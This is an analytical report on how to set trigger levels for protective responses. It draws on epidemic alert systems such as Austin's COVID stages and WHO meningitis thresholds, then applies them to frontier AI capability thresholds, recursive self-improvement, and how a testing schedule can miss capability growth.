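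The Delta variant changed both the growth rate and the number of hospital patients per infection. *Projections for Austin's COVID-19 Staged Alert System* (Arslan, Morton and colleagues, 2021) assumed that Delta was 1.65 times as transmissible as earlier variants and that people with symptoms were 80% more likely to be hospitalized. Austin's alert system had five stages by then. The city was in stage 2 from mid-May 2021, reached stage 4 on 23 July and entered stage 5, the strictest, on 5 August.

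By November the stages started at 5, 15, 30 and 50 admissions a day. The threshold for the strictest stage had fallen from 120 to 50. The loss of beds alone would have lowered it to about 72, according to the general formula.

Arslan and colleagues retested these levels with Delta, vaccination and waning immunity in the model. In 21% of runs the city relaxed to the new lowest stage, green, before the end of the year, and every time a rapid surge followed that could threaten intensive-care capacity. Green has no restrictions, whereas the blue stage above it cuts transmission by an estimated 54%, so moving from blue to green more than doubles transmission at once. A low admission count cannot be used to predict this surge, because it reflects growth under the old restrictions.

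They proposed an extra condition for relaxing restrictions. Reported cases over the previous seven days would have to fall below 10 per 100,000 people before the city moved from yellow to blue, and below 5 before it moved to green. Case counts would not be used to tighten restrictions. Testing seemed to find a larger share of infections after a surge, which made case counts more useful for deciding when to relax.

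With Delta, the surges disappeared from the simulation. The modellers then tried two hypothetical variants that were 2 and 2.5 times as transmissible as the strains before Delta. The new conditions prevented a surge with the first variant but only delayed and slowed the growth of the second. A week after the paper appeared, South Africa reported the Omicron variant, which spread partly by infecting people who already had some immunity. The retest had not covered greater infection of people with immunity, because the hypothetical variants differed from Delta only in transmissibility.

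### What the 95% depends on

The 95% in the Austin plan is a share of simulated epidemics. It applies to the real epidemic only if the model has the right structure and people behave as modeled. The simulations allow for chance and for uncertainty about several properties of the disease, but they treat each stage's effect on transmission as known. That effect largely determines the growth rate, so the 95% leaves out much of the uncertainty about growth.

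Estimates of how much restrictions reduced transmission in Austin fell substantially within months. With data up to mid-April 2020, Duque and colleagues estimated that the city's first stay-home order had reduced transmission by 95%, and they assumed 90% for later lockdowns because they expected people to comply less. The later estimate for the red stage was 78%. On the later model's scale, a 90% reduction gives a reproduction number of about 0.47, so each round of infections is less than half the size of the last. A 78% reduction gives 1.02, so the epidemic doesn't shrink until more people are immune.

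Duque and colleagues also found that their triggers were fairly robust to less distancing between lockdowns, but not to weaker protection of people at high risk. If precautions cut transmission to these people by 95%, the best trigger for a lockdown was 80 admissions a day until the end of September 2020, and 215 after that. If the cut was only 80%, the best triggers were 30 until the end of July and 110 after that, and the expected time in lockdown rose from 135 days to 346. A city that planned for 95% but achieved 80% would have started its first lockdown at almost three times the best level.

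An arbitrary, overly cautious trigger of 50 admissions a day would have kept the hospitals within capacity but added more than 150 days of lockdown.

The probability of staying within capacity also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* compared four strategies. The contact-tracing strategy was the most likely to stay below 109 intensive-care patients per million people, but it was also more likely than two of the others to exceed 400. Yang and colleagues therefore also counted patient-days without an intensive-care bed. In the worst 1% of runs, there were at least 374 such days under the Austin plan and at least 2,948 under the French rule.

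The tenfold step in cost from one stage to the next is another assumption, and such assumptions can determine which policy is best. In the simpler model of *Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions*, the best policy for a mild disease is to do nothing. Once the disease is severe enough relative to the cost of restrictions, the best policy switches abruptly to holding the reproduction number at 1. Near that point, a small change in the assumed costs can switch the best policy from one to the other.

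### Imperial College's on-off triggers

Two months before Austin adopted its stages, researchers at Imperial College London had simulated a similar rule for Great Britain. Their paper, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), is known as Report 9, and the British government had its results in March 2020. Under the simulated rule, social distancing and school closures start when weekly new intensive-care cases pass an "on" level and stop when they fall to a quarter of that level. Sick people isolate and their households quarantine throughout.

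Ferguson and colleagues called such rules robust to uncertainty about R0, the reproduction number when nobody is immune and there are no restrictions. The table gives their results for an "on" level of 100 cases a week. Britain could provide about 5,000 intensive-care beds.

| R0 | Peak intensive-care patients, all measures | Share of time with distancing in force, all measures | Peak intensive-care patients, schools open |
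|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1,300 | 61% | 3,500 |
| 2.2 | 1,600 | 66% | 7,700 |
| 2.4 | 1,800 | 77% | 11,000 |
| 2.6 | 1,800 | 84% | 16,000 |

When all the measures are used, a more transmissible virus mainly means more time under restrictions, and the peak stays far below capacity. An on-off rule has this advantage over a lockdown of fixed length only if the restrictions are strong enough to stop growth. With schools open, the peak exceeds capacity when R0 is 2.2 or higher, and a lower trigger does not help. At an R0 of 2.4, the peak is 11,000 whether distancing starts at 60 cases a week or at 100.

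The range of R0 was also too narrow. If each infection took the model's average of 6.5 days to pass on, R0 values from 2.0 to 2.6 would give doubling times of 6.5 to 4.7 days. Ferguson later put the British doubling time at three to four days.

That difference matters for the report's advice to act before intensive-care admissions exceeded 200 a week. Patients in the model stayed in intensive care for an average of 10 days, so 5,000 beds could take about 3,500 new patients a week, roughly 17 times the trigger. Admissions would grow from 200 a week to that limit in about 21 days if they doubled every 5 days, but in only about 12 if they doubled every 3. Ferguson and colleagues expected restrictions to take two to three weeks to show in hospital cases.

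Fast growth and long delays also caused problems for on-off rules in other simulations. In *A modelling study highlights the power of detecting and isolating*, lockdown began when half the intensive-care beds were occupied, and with an R0 of 4 the hospitals collapsed in every area. The trigger was late and the response was weak, since lockdown only brought the reproduction number down to 1. *COVID-19 Intervention Scenarios for a Long-term Disease Management* found that cases rose well above the intended level, leaving only short periods when restrictions could be relaxed. It recommends low triggers, which protected hospitals better for the same amount of restriction.

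The timing of a trigger that counts intensive-care patients also depends on how severe the disease is. Imperial College London's *Timing and local triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs)* (2020) compared a worst case with a milder scenario in which a quarter as many infected people needed hospital care. The same number of infections then produces a quarter as many intensive-care cases, so infections double twice more before the count reaches a fixed trigger. When counties waited for 20 intensive-care cases in a week before starting case isolation and household quarantine, these measures cut peak demand for beds by 40% in the worst case but by only 21% in the milder one. When they acted at the first case, the reduction was about 50% in both.

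Acting early was worse for a stricter package that also closed schools and kept the whole population apart. Two months of these measures cut the worst-case peak by 15% if counties acted at the first case, and by 67% if they waited for 20 cases. The early start left most people susceptible, so the epidemic returned when the measures ended.

### Optimal lockdowns that fail when mistimed

If a lockdown can last only a fixed time, there is a best moment to start it. Morris and colleagues proved what the ideal lockdown looks like in the simplest standard model, in which people are susceptible, infectious or recovered. During the first phase, the authorities adjust restrictions so that the reproduction number is exactly 1. The number of infectious people stays constant while more of the population becomes immune. In the second phase they stop transmission completely. The share of normal contact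 that they allow is

b(t) = γ / (β S(t)) in the first phase, and b(t) = 0 in the second

Here β is the transmission rate, γ the recovery rate, and S(t) the share of people still susceptible. If the lockdown has to be short, the best plan skips the first phase.

No government could fine-tune contact like this, but a constant level of restrictions, started at the right time, does almost as well. All these optimal plans produce two equal peaks, one during the lockdown and one after it. A government that sees no second peak started too late, because an earlier lockdown of the same length would have given a lower peak.

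The plans are fragile because the best starting time falls while infections are still growing almost exponentially. With the COVID-like values that Morris and colleagues used (an R0 of 3 and an infectious period of 14 days), infections at first double every 4.9 days, so a week's delay can multiply them by up to 2.7. If the lockdown starts late, infections peak on the day it begins, and nothing done later can lower that peak.

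A mild measure that reduces transmission by 25% throughout the epidemic lengthens the initial doubling time to 7.8 days. Delaying the lockdown by a week then worsens the outcome by a factor of at most 1.9. The measure adds little if the lockdown is perfectly timed. Austin's yellow and orange stages slow growth in a similar way.

The result applies only partly to the Austin plan. Because the plan's trigger is based on hospital admissions, restrictions start earlier when growth is fast, and they can last as long as necessary and return if admissions rise again. But admissions still lag behind infections, a delay that Morris and colleagues left out by assuming that the government knows exactly how many people are infected. With realistic data, an optimal plan would be more fragile than their results suggest.

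### Weekly thresholds for meningitis

Health authorities in Africa's meningitis belt, which runs from Senegal to Ethiopia, use much simpler trigger levels from the World Health Organization (WHO). At the alert level, a district strengthens surveillance, confirms cases in the laboratory and prepares to respond. At the epidemic level, it begins mass vaccination. WHO's *Managing meningitis epidemics in Africa* includes the levels as revised in 2014.

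| Population | Alert level | Epidemic level |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 to 100,000 | 3 cases per 100,000 in a week | 10 cases per 100,000 in a week |
| Under 30,000 | 2 cases in a week, or more than in earlier non-epidemic years | 5 cases in a week, or a doubling of cases over three weeks |

WHO based the revision on records of past outbreaks. WHO's *Meningitis outbreak response in sub-Saharan Africa* explains that the older guidelines dealt mainly with serogroup A, the type of bacterium behind most epidemics until countries began to introduce a new vaccine against it in 2010. Serogroup W then became more important. Researchers tested different trigger levels on weekly serogroup W data from 2002 to 2013 and estimated how many further cases vaccination would have prevented. A trigger of ten cases per 100,000 in a week predicted epidemics well, where they defined an epidemic as 100 cases per 100,000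 over a season. Leake, Kone and colleagues had earlier checked the older trigger levels against the epidemics of 1997. Partly because of their study, WHO came to regard those levels as sensitive and specific for serogroup A, meaning that they detected most epidemics and rarely gave false alarms.

Testing trigger levels on old records requires no theory of how the disease spreads or estimate of how well people will comply. A district needs only a weekly count of cases to use the result. But the method assumes that future epidemics will grow like past ones, which is why a new analysis was needed when a new serogroup became dominant. Unlike the Austin simulation, it also cannot show what would happen under untried measures.

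Small populations need a different rule because one or two cases can reach the usual thresholds. In a district of 20,000 people, the alert rate corresponds to 0.6 cases a week, so a single case would trigger an alert, and the epidemic rate corresponds to two cases a week. WHO's minimum of five cases is equivalent to 25 per 100,000 in such a district. This higher threshold causes fewer false alarms, and the alternative condition, a doubling of cases over three weeks, can catch an outbreak that is growing from very few cases.

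Very large populations have the opposite problem, because the average can hide a local outbreak. *Modelling COVID-19 contagion* simulated England with a single national trigger of 2,240 cases a day. Two short simulated lockdowns, totalling 19 days, controlled the national epidemic but did not prevent an outbreak in Leicester. WHO reduces this risk by requiring districts of more than 100,000 people to apply the levels to smaller areas.

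The epidemic level gives little warning compared with the time it takes to vaccinate. If weekly cases double every week, a district that has just had 10 cases per 100,000 in a week has had a total of about 20 per 100,000 since the season began, and the total reaches 100 about 16 days later. If they double every two weeks, the total is already about 34 and reaches 100 after 22 days. (Both doubling times are invented.) The median response time was 36 days in 14 outbreaks of serogroups other than A where authorities vaccinated. Vaccination at that speed would come too late to prevent an epidemic in either example, though it could still shorten one.

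Starting the same 36-day response at the alert level would add 12 days of warning in the faster epidemic, for a total of 28, and 24 days in the slower one, for a total of 46. The vaccine would therefore arrive in time only in the slower epidemic, where cases double every two weeks.

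## Growth patterns that make a fixed trigger level fail

The formula for a trigger level assumes that the doubling time stays constant from the day the trigger fires until the response works. If the doubling time is constant but planners have estimated it wrongly, a larger safety buffer protects them. The problem is harder when growth is not a steady exponential, because a trigger level that was right when planners set it can be wrong by the time it fires. Growth may speed up, come in jumps, come from sources that the test schedule ignores, change pace just after someone has measured it, or level off.

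### Accelerating growth

Suppose a model's time horizon takes 120 days to double, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before (invented figures). The first four doublings take 120, 96, 77 and 61 days, or 354 days in all, compared with 480 at a constant pace. If the first doubling takes d days and each one takes a fraction q of the time of the last, n doublings take

d × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

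As n grows, q^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches d / (1 − q), which is 600 days in this example, so all later doublings fit within 600 days, however many there are. No real quantity can double infinitely often, so growth has to slow before then, but the arithmetic does not show when.

The next table uses the 274-day response time from the earlier AI example. It shows how much growth occurs during the response if the doubling time stays constant after the trigger fires, and how much occurs if it keeps shrinking.

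| Next doubling when the trigger fires | Growth in 274 days, constant pace | Growth in 274 days, accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 4.9x | 6.7x |
| 96 days | 7.2x | 14x |
| 77 days | 12x | 49x |
| 61 days | 22x | about 1,000x |
| 49 days | 48x | no limit |

A developer that sets its trigger when the doubling time is 120 days chooses a buffer of 4.9x. If doublings keep getting shorter and the model reaches the trigger two doublings later, its horizon grows 49x during the response. With a threshold of concern of 40 hours, the horizon is about 400 hours by the time the safeguards begin to work. Measuring the doubling time again when the trigger fires helps only partly. A developer that measures 77 days and assumes the doubling time will stay constant expects 12x growth, about a quarter of the actual 49x. Once the next doubling takes less than 55 days, all the remaining doublings fit within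 the response time, so no buffer is large enough.

Accelerating growth first shows up as a doubling time that keeps falling from one period to the next, which makes the points on a logarithmic chart curve upwards. The curve is barely visible at first. After two doublings, the accelerating series is only 24 days ahead of the steady one. The upper error margin for a single model can be far larger than that, as with METR's margin for Claude Opus 4.5, which corresponds to more than 140 days of growth at a 120-day doubling time. After four doublings the lead is 126 days, but by then the next doubling takes only 49 days.

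### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI progress could accelerate in this way because AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write whole files. If better models make research faster, the next models arrive sooner and speed up research again. But faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so progress accelerates only if the help from better models outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

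Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition with three factors. Progress sustains its own acceleration, without more staff or more computing power, if

(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Algorithmic efficiency is high when reaching a given capability takes little training compute. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so this first factor is about 1. The third factor comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale combining many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which makes the third factor 6.5. The second factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about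 0.15, meaning that each additional ECI point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which is about 9% a point when compounded over 16 points. An average of 15% a point would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, but they also think the effect per point is rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the present value.

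METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic strengthened the case for acceleration by estimating a 1.9-fold speed-up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model is less than about five ECI points ahead of Mythos 5, that doubling would satisfy the 15% condition. However, the ratings came from informal polls and interviews, and a researcher who works twice as fast doesn't produce twice as much research if experiments must still wait for computing power.

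METR also warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). In reply, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

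Estimates of the speed-up rose quickly during the autumn. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put it at 1.5x or more about six weeks before METR's report. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback from better models to better research.) Outsiders could hardly have made these estimates. Thezvi points out that the released models alone are consistent with a single step up at Mythos and no other change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, so someone who watches only public releases will notice it late.

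If time horizons sped up by the same 1.9x, a doubling time of 131 days would fall to 69 days, and the buffer needed for a 274-day response would rise from 4.3x to 16x. The 95% interval for the speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, gives buffers from 9x to 58x. This would still be a one-time speed-up, which is less dangerous than the pattern in the table, where growth keeps getting faster.

### Acceleration that starts before anyone can see it

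Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates fast progress from self-amplifying progress by means of a reproduction number like the one for epidemics:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly better AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and training to reach the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. The effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. In Burtsev's basic model, hiring researchers or buying chips speeds up progress without changing R, so a steep trend does not prove that R is above 1.

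A steady trend does not prove that progress isn't self-amplifying. In Burtsev's model, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R in each development cycle. With an R of 1.1 and a six-month cycle (both invented), the effect would take at least about 3.6 years to double. With an R of 2, it could double in six months. A developer could therefore be in the self-amplifying regime for years before this was visible in its capability curve.

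Measuring one company is not enough. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number (R) of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published methods and tools. Their combined R is then 1.1, so together they can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

Some researchers propose using the speed of progress as an indicator. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) sets its threshold of concern at AI that speeds up software progress to three times its 2020–23 rate, and its warning sign at twice the 2020–23 rate. To avoid reacting to a chance burst of progress, a developer would look for three years' worth of progress within 18 months. One year's worth in six months would be enough if AI were very likely the cause. METR's findings come close to the six-month version, but they use benchmark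 scores and a later baseline.

This warning would be short in the accelerating example. The doubling time falls from 60 days, when growth is twice as fast as at the start, to 40 days, when it is three times as fast, in 100 days. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) believe that most safety practices need over two years of preparation, longer than the 600 days that contain every doubling in the example. They call it "adaptation lag" when safety measures and government oversight fall behind the capabilities they are meant to control. Forethought recognises that its first sign fails if the acceleration is sudden, so it adds a second test of how many AI research tasks a model can do alone.

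Most forecasters thought a large acceleration unlikely. In a METR study from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8%. These forecasts predate the speed-up at Anthropic. In a 2026 note for METR, two of Cunningham's group wrote that there were several reasons an acceleration might not last, but that the evidence for any of them was not overwhelming and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This evidence does not justify planning on acceleration as the most likely case, but it does make a constant doubling time a risky assumption when the response takes nine months.

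### Jumps

A safety buffer helps only if some model is measured between the trigger level and the threshold of concern. Suppose the buffer is 6x, meaning the threshold is six times the trigger level. If a model just under the trigger level has a successor that is 8x better, the successor will be about a third above the threshold, and no test will have shown a model inside the buffer.

The chance that the first model above the trigger level is already above the threshold depends on how much each model improves on the last. If every step were 8x, and the trigger level were equally likely to fall anywhere between two models on a logarithmic scale, the chance would be 14%. With 16x steps it would be 35%, and with steps of 6x or less it would be zero. Steps of 8x would be unusual for time horizons. With a doubling time of 131 days and a new model every six months, the average step is 2.6x, and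 an 8x step would equal 13 months of growth.

Claude Mythos Preview was a smaller jump. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, it scored about 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, so it arrived about five months early. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, was about one point above the same trend line. A single jump like this shortens the developer's warning time by five months once, while a lasting increase in the growth rate would shorten it further with every later model.

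Test scores can jump much further. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, the result the foundation uses to compare it with other models (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The score rose 60-fold in the first step and doubled in the second. If a developer had set a trigger level at 5% and a threshold of concern at 30% (invented values that give a 6x buffer), none of these scores would have fallen between them.

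A test score can jump more sharply than the underlying skill. Suppose a test gives credit only when a model takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 77% of the time passes 0.5% of attempts, one at 94% passes about 30%, and one at 98% passes about two thirds. Across these three models, the error rate per step falls only about fourfold and then threefold. Their scores resemble those on ARC-AGI-3. If something similar happened there, the underlying skill grew fast but much more smoothly than the scores. The danger could still arrive suddenly, because a cyberattack that needs 20 correct steps also usually fails until a model gets nearly every step right.

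The best early sign is therefore a measure of partial progress. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and records how many steps each model completes. A rise from 10 steps to 20 gives warning while the share of attacks completed in full is still zero. An unusually large planned training run is another early sign, and developers know about it before there is a model to test.

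### Growth that the test schedule does not count

The 4x and 6x test intervals measure growth in effective compute, which leaves out much of the capability developers add after the main training run through fine-tuning, tools and more computation on each task. Customers and attackers can make some of these improvements too. A model can therefore move closer to the threshold of concern without any change in the effective compute that determines when it is next tested.

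Estimates of algorithmic progress indicate roughly how much growth a schedule could miss. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study that found efficiency tripled each year for the main training run alone. For the whole process, including later training, one estimate is 3.5x a year and a newer one, from 2026, is 10x. Because computation is also tripling each year, total growth is 9x a year by the lowest figure and 30x by the highest. If a developer assumes 9x growth when the true rate is 30x, a 6x buffer that it expects to last 9.8 months will last only 6.3.

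AISI's cybersecurity tests show how much a model's performance depends on the computation it uses when run. In the main set of tasks, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the limit recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Its simulated attacks allow up to 100 million tokens, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. A fixed limit makes models comparable over time, but because recent models benefit most from extra tokens, the measured trend leaves out an increasingly important source of growth.

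One can convert this into training compute with two figures from Cunningham and colleagues. In their model, the work AI can do is proportional to C^γ × K, where C is capability (the exponential of the ECI score), K is the computation spent on running the models, and γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. Capability rises with training compute to the power 6.5. Multiplying training compute by t therefore has the same effect as multiplying running computation by t^(6.5γ), where the exponent is between about 1 and 2. By this estimate, raising the limit from 2.5 to 100 million tokens, a factor of 40, is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 7 to 44. Even the low end would use up a 6x buffer without any new training. The estimate is rough because γ rests on a 2023 report and combines studies of different tasks and models.

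The software around the model can matter as much. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it again with features designed by OpenAI that help the model manage its working notes and earlier observations, and it scored 99.9%. A safety test with the plainer software would have missed more than a third of what the model could do.

Models also change between releases. After AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer version of the same model. That version was the first model to complete a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If AISI had scheduled tests only for new models, it would not have tested this version.

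To check for capability growth left out of its testing schedule, a developer can retest an old model every few months with the newest tools and a larger token budget. Any rise in the score comes from sources other than the main training run. If the rise is large compared with the buffer, the schedule is based on the wrong measure of growth.

### A trend that breaks soon after someone fits it

Planners calculate the trigger level from past growth and assume that the trend will last at least as long as the response takes. The trends AISI estimated for cybersecurity did not last that long. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, based on tasks that models complete 80% of the time. AISI then tested Mythos Preview and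 OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both performed well above either trend.

For an organisation that needs nine months to respond, the November estimate implies a buffer of 2.2x and the February estimate implies 3.8x. If the February estimate was right, a trigger level based on the November one would lead to an overshoot of about 1.7x. The revision came after three months, so an organisation that started responding in November would have learned it was behind schedule when two thirds of the work remained. The newer models imply an even larger buffer, but nobody can yet say how large.

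AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which imply buffers of 4.6x and 3.5x. These results make the estimate look reliable for the models already in the data, but they don't show whether the next model will follow the trend.

An early sign of faster growth is a new model far above the range that the trend predicts. If the trend still held and the errors were independent, each new model would have a 2.5% chance of landing above the 95% range, and two in a row would do so about once in 1,600 cases. The errors are not independent, because developers learn from each other and AISI used the same tasks for both models, so an error in those tasks would have affected both results. Two such results are still a strong reason to recalculate the trigger level before anyone knows the new doubling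 time.

The size of a break in the trend is hard to measure when models can solve nearly all of a test's hardest tasks. Only six tasks in AISI's set take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time and the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI therefore could not say whether the two models were an isolated departure from the trend or the beginning of a faster one. Mythos Preview barely changed the trend on METR's tasks, which cover software more broadly. AISI calculates that the doubling time on those tasks since late 2024 is 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. The break may therefore be specific to cybersecurity, which is a reason to set each danger's trigger level from its own trend.

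Breaks in the growth trend also happen in epidemics. Austin's planners had to retest their alert levels when the Delta variant arrived, but they could estimate how transmissible Delta was from places where it had spread earlier. AI developers at the frontier can't do the same, because no other developer is ahead of them.

### Slowing growth

Growth can also level off after the trigger fires but before it reaches the threshold of concern, so the developer builds safeguards against a danger that never arrives. Suppose the time horizon follows an S-shaped curve that begins with a doubling time of 131 days and levels off at 30 hours, while the threshold of concern is 40 hours (invented figures). A trigger set for steady growth fires at 9.4 hours. When the safeguards are ready 274 days later, the horizon is about 20 hours instead of the expected 40.

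The first sign of a ceiling is a lengthening doubling time, but it comes late and is easy to misread. On such a curve, the growth rate does not halve until the horizon is halfway to its ceiling. At 5 hours, the doubling time would be 157 days with a ceiling of 30 hours and 138 days with a ceiling of 100 hours. Both values fall within METR's 95% interval for the trend since 2023, which ran from 107 to 161 days, so the developer could not tell whether the curve would stop below the threshold or pass it. A test that has become too easy produces the same flattening, so planners should check whether the slowdown also appears on a harder test before they believe it.

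One reason given for expecting AI progress to slow is that AI may help only with the easy part of research. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and note that several prominent observers think agents are so far taking only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. Six AI models started from a recent record, with a budget of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because METR estimated that each 1% of extra speed had cost about $2,500 in human work, so people would have gained only about 4% for $10,000.

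Another reason is that progress in one part of the work soon makes another part the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that initially use equal amounts of compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the two together become 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold gain in the same process adds only 9%, and the combined gain can never reach 2x. They call the result a "growth spurt". A planner who fits a trend during the spurt would see what looks like the start of an acceleration.

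Computing power could be such a bottleneck. Some evidence indicates that better algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, so new algorithms would help less and less if training runs stopped growing. Further growth in computing power requires chips, electricity, money and public consent. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. High-quality data may also run short.

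In Burtsev's model, the same process can produce both a spurt and a plateau. As research approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve, σ rises and R falls. Burtsev sets the starting point at 0, the limit at 1 and σ at 2/(1 − x), where x is the capability reached. If the strength of the feedback, χa, stays at an invented value of 4, R starts at 2 and falls below 1 past the halfway point. Progress therefore amplifies itself only over the first half of the range. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit further away and start the process again.

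Evidence from inside the companies does not show a plateau yet. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no sign at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further gains. However, according to thezvi, Anthropic had METR's analysis of bottlenecks removed from the published version. Wrongly expecting a plateau is also the more dangerous error for planners, because safeguards then come too late.

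### Comparison of the five patterns

| Pattern | Assumption that breaks | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating growth | The doubling time stays constant during the response | Doubling times keep falling from one period to the next, including for unreleased models | Recalculate the trigger often, and shorten the response time by building safeguards in advance |
| Jumps | Some model will be measured inside the buffer | Partial progress on long tasks, or an unusually large planned training run | Test unfinished models, and hold a new model back until its results are in |
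| Uncounted growth | The test schedule covers every source of growth | An old model scores higher with new tools or more tokens | Test by calendar as well as by compute, with the best tools available |
| Broken trend | Growth will stay on the fitted trend | New models land well above the predicted range | Lower the trigger at once and refit the trend later |
| Slowing growth | The quantity will reach the threshold of concern | Doubling times lengthen on a test that is still hard enough | Keep the safeguards that are cheap, and postpone the expensive ones |

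## Triggers that adjust to the observed growth rate

A fixed trigger level is based on a past estimate of the growth rate. Planners can instead write a rule that uses the latest estimate. The rule can change the trigger level when growth changes, or start the response when the growth rate itself rises. Planners can also use a statistical test to watch for a break in the trend. They then don't have to predict when growth will speed up, but they must measure the change while there is still time to respond.

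### A trigger level that moves

Under version 2.0 of its framework (February 2025), Google DeepMind could already test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress outran the safety buffer. Version 3.1 (April 2026) kept this option and added another reason to move a threshold. If a model reaches an alert threshold but is still far from the critical capability level, and the risks remain acceptable, the company may update the threshold, which in practice means raising it. Under version 2.0, it would have considered adding further tests instead. In both versions, the company decides whether to adjust the threshold and by how much.

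A developer could make this a definite rule by calculating the time left before the measured value reaches the threshold of concern. This is the earlier expression d × log2(D/N), where D is the threshold, N is the latest measured value and d is a short but still plausible doubling time. The developer starts its response once the time left is no longer than the response time. It re-estimates d after every test, so the trigger level falls when growth speeds up.

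In the earlier AI example, the threshold of concern is a time horizon of 40 hours and the response time is 274 days. Suppose the developer measures a horizon of 3 hours and considers 107 days the shortest plausible doubling time. At the next test, 91 days later, the horizon is 6 hours, and the developer shortens its estimate to 85 days (these measurements are invented).

| | First test | Second test, old estimate | Second test, new estimate |
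|---|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 3 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Shortest plausible doubling time | 107 days | 107 days | 85 days |
| Time left | 400 days | 293 days | 233 days |
| Trigger level | 6.8 hours | 6.8 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Decision | Wait | Wait | Start |

The new estimate lowers the trigger level below the measured horizon, so the developer starts at once. Analysis and building take 183 days, and the safeguards are ready 50 days early even at the faster rate. With the old estimate, the developer would have waited 91 days for another test, and the safeguards would have been 41 days late.

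A moving trigger is more sensitive to measurement error than a fixed one. If the second model's true horizon was 5 hours but the test measured 6, the error makes the model look closer to the threshold and growth look faster. A rise from 3 to 5 hours in 91 days implies a doubling time of 123 days, whereas a rise from 3 to 6 implies 91. The developer can reduce this problem by estimating growth from more models, but the trigger then reacts more slowly to a real change in growth. Even a frequently updated trigger lags behind when growth is still accelerating.

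### A faster pace as the trigger

When the danger is that AI will speed up AI research, developers can measure the growth rate itself. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automated research is probably the cause.

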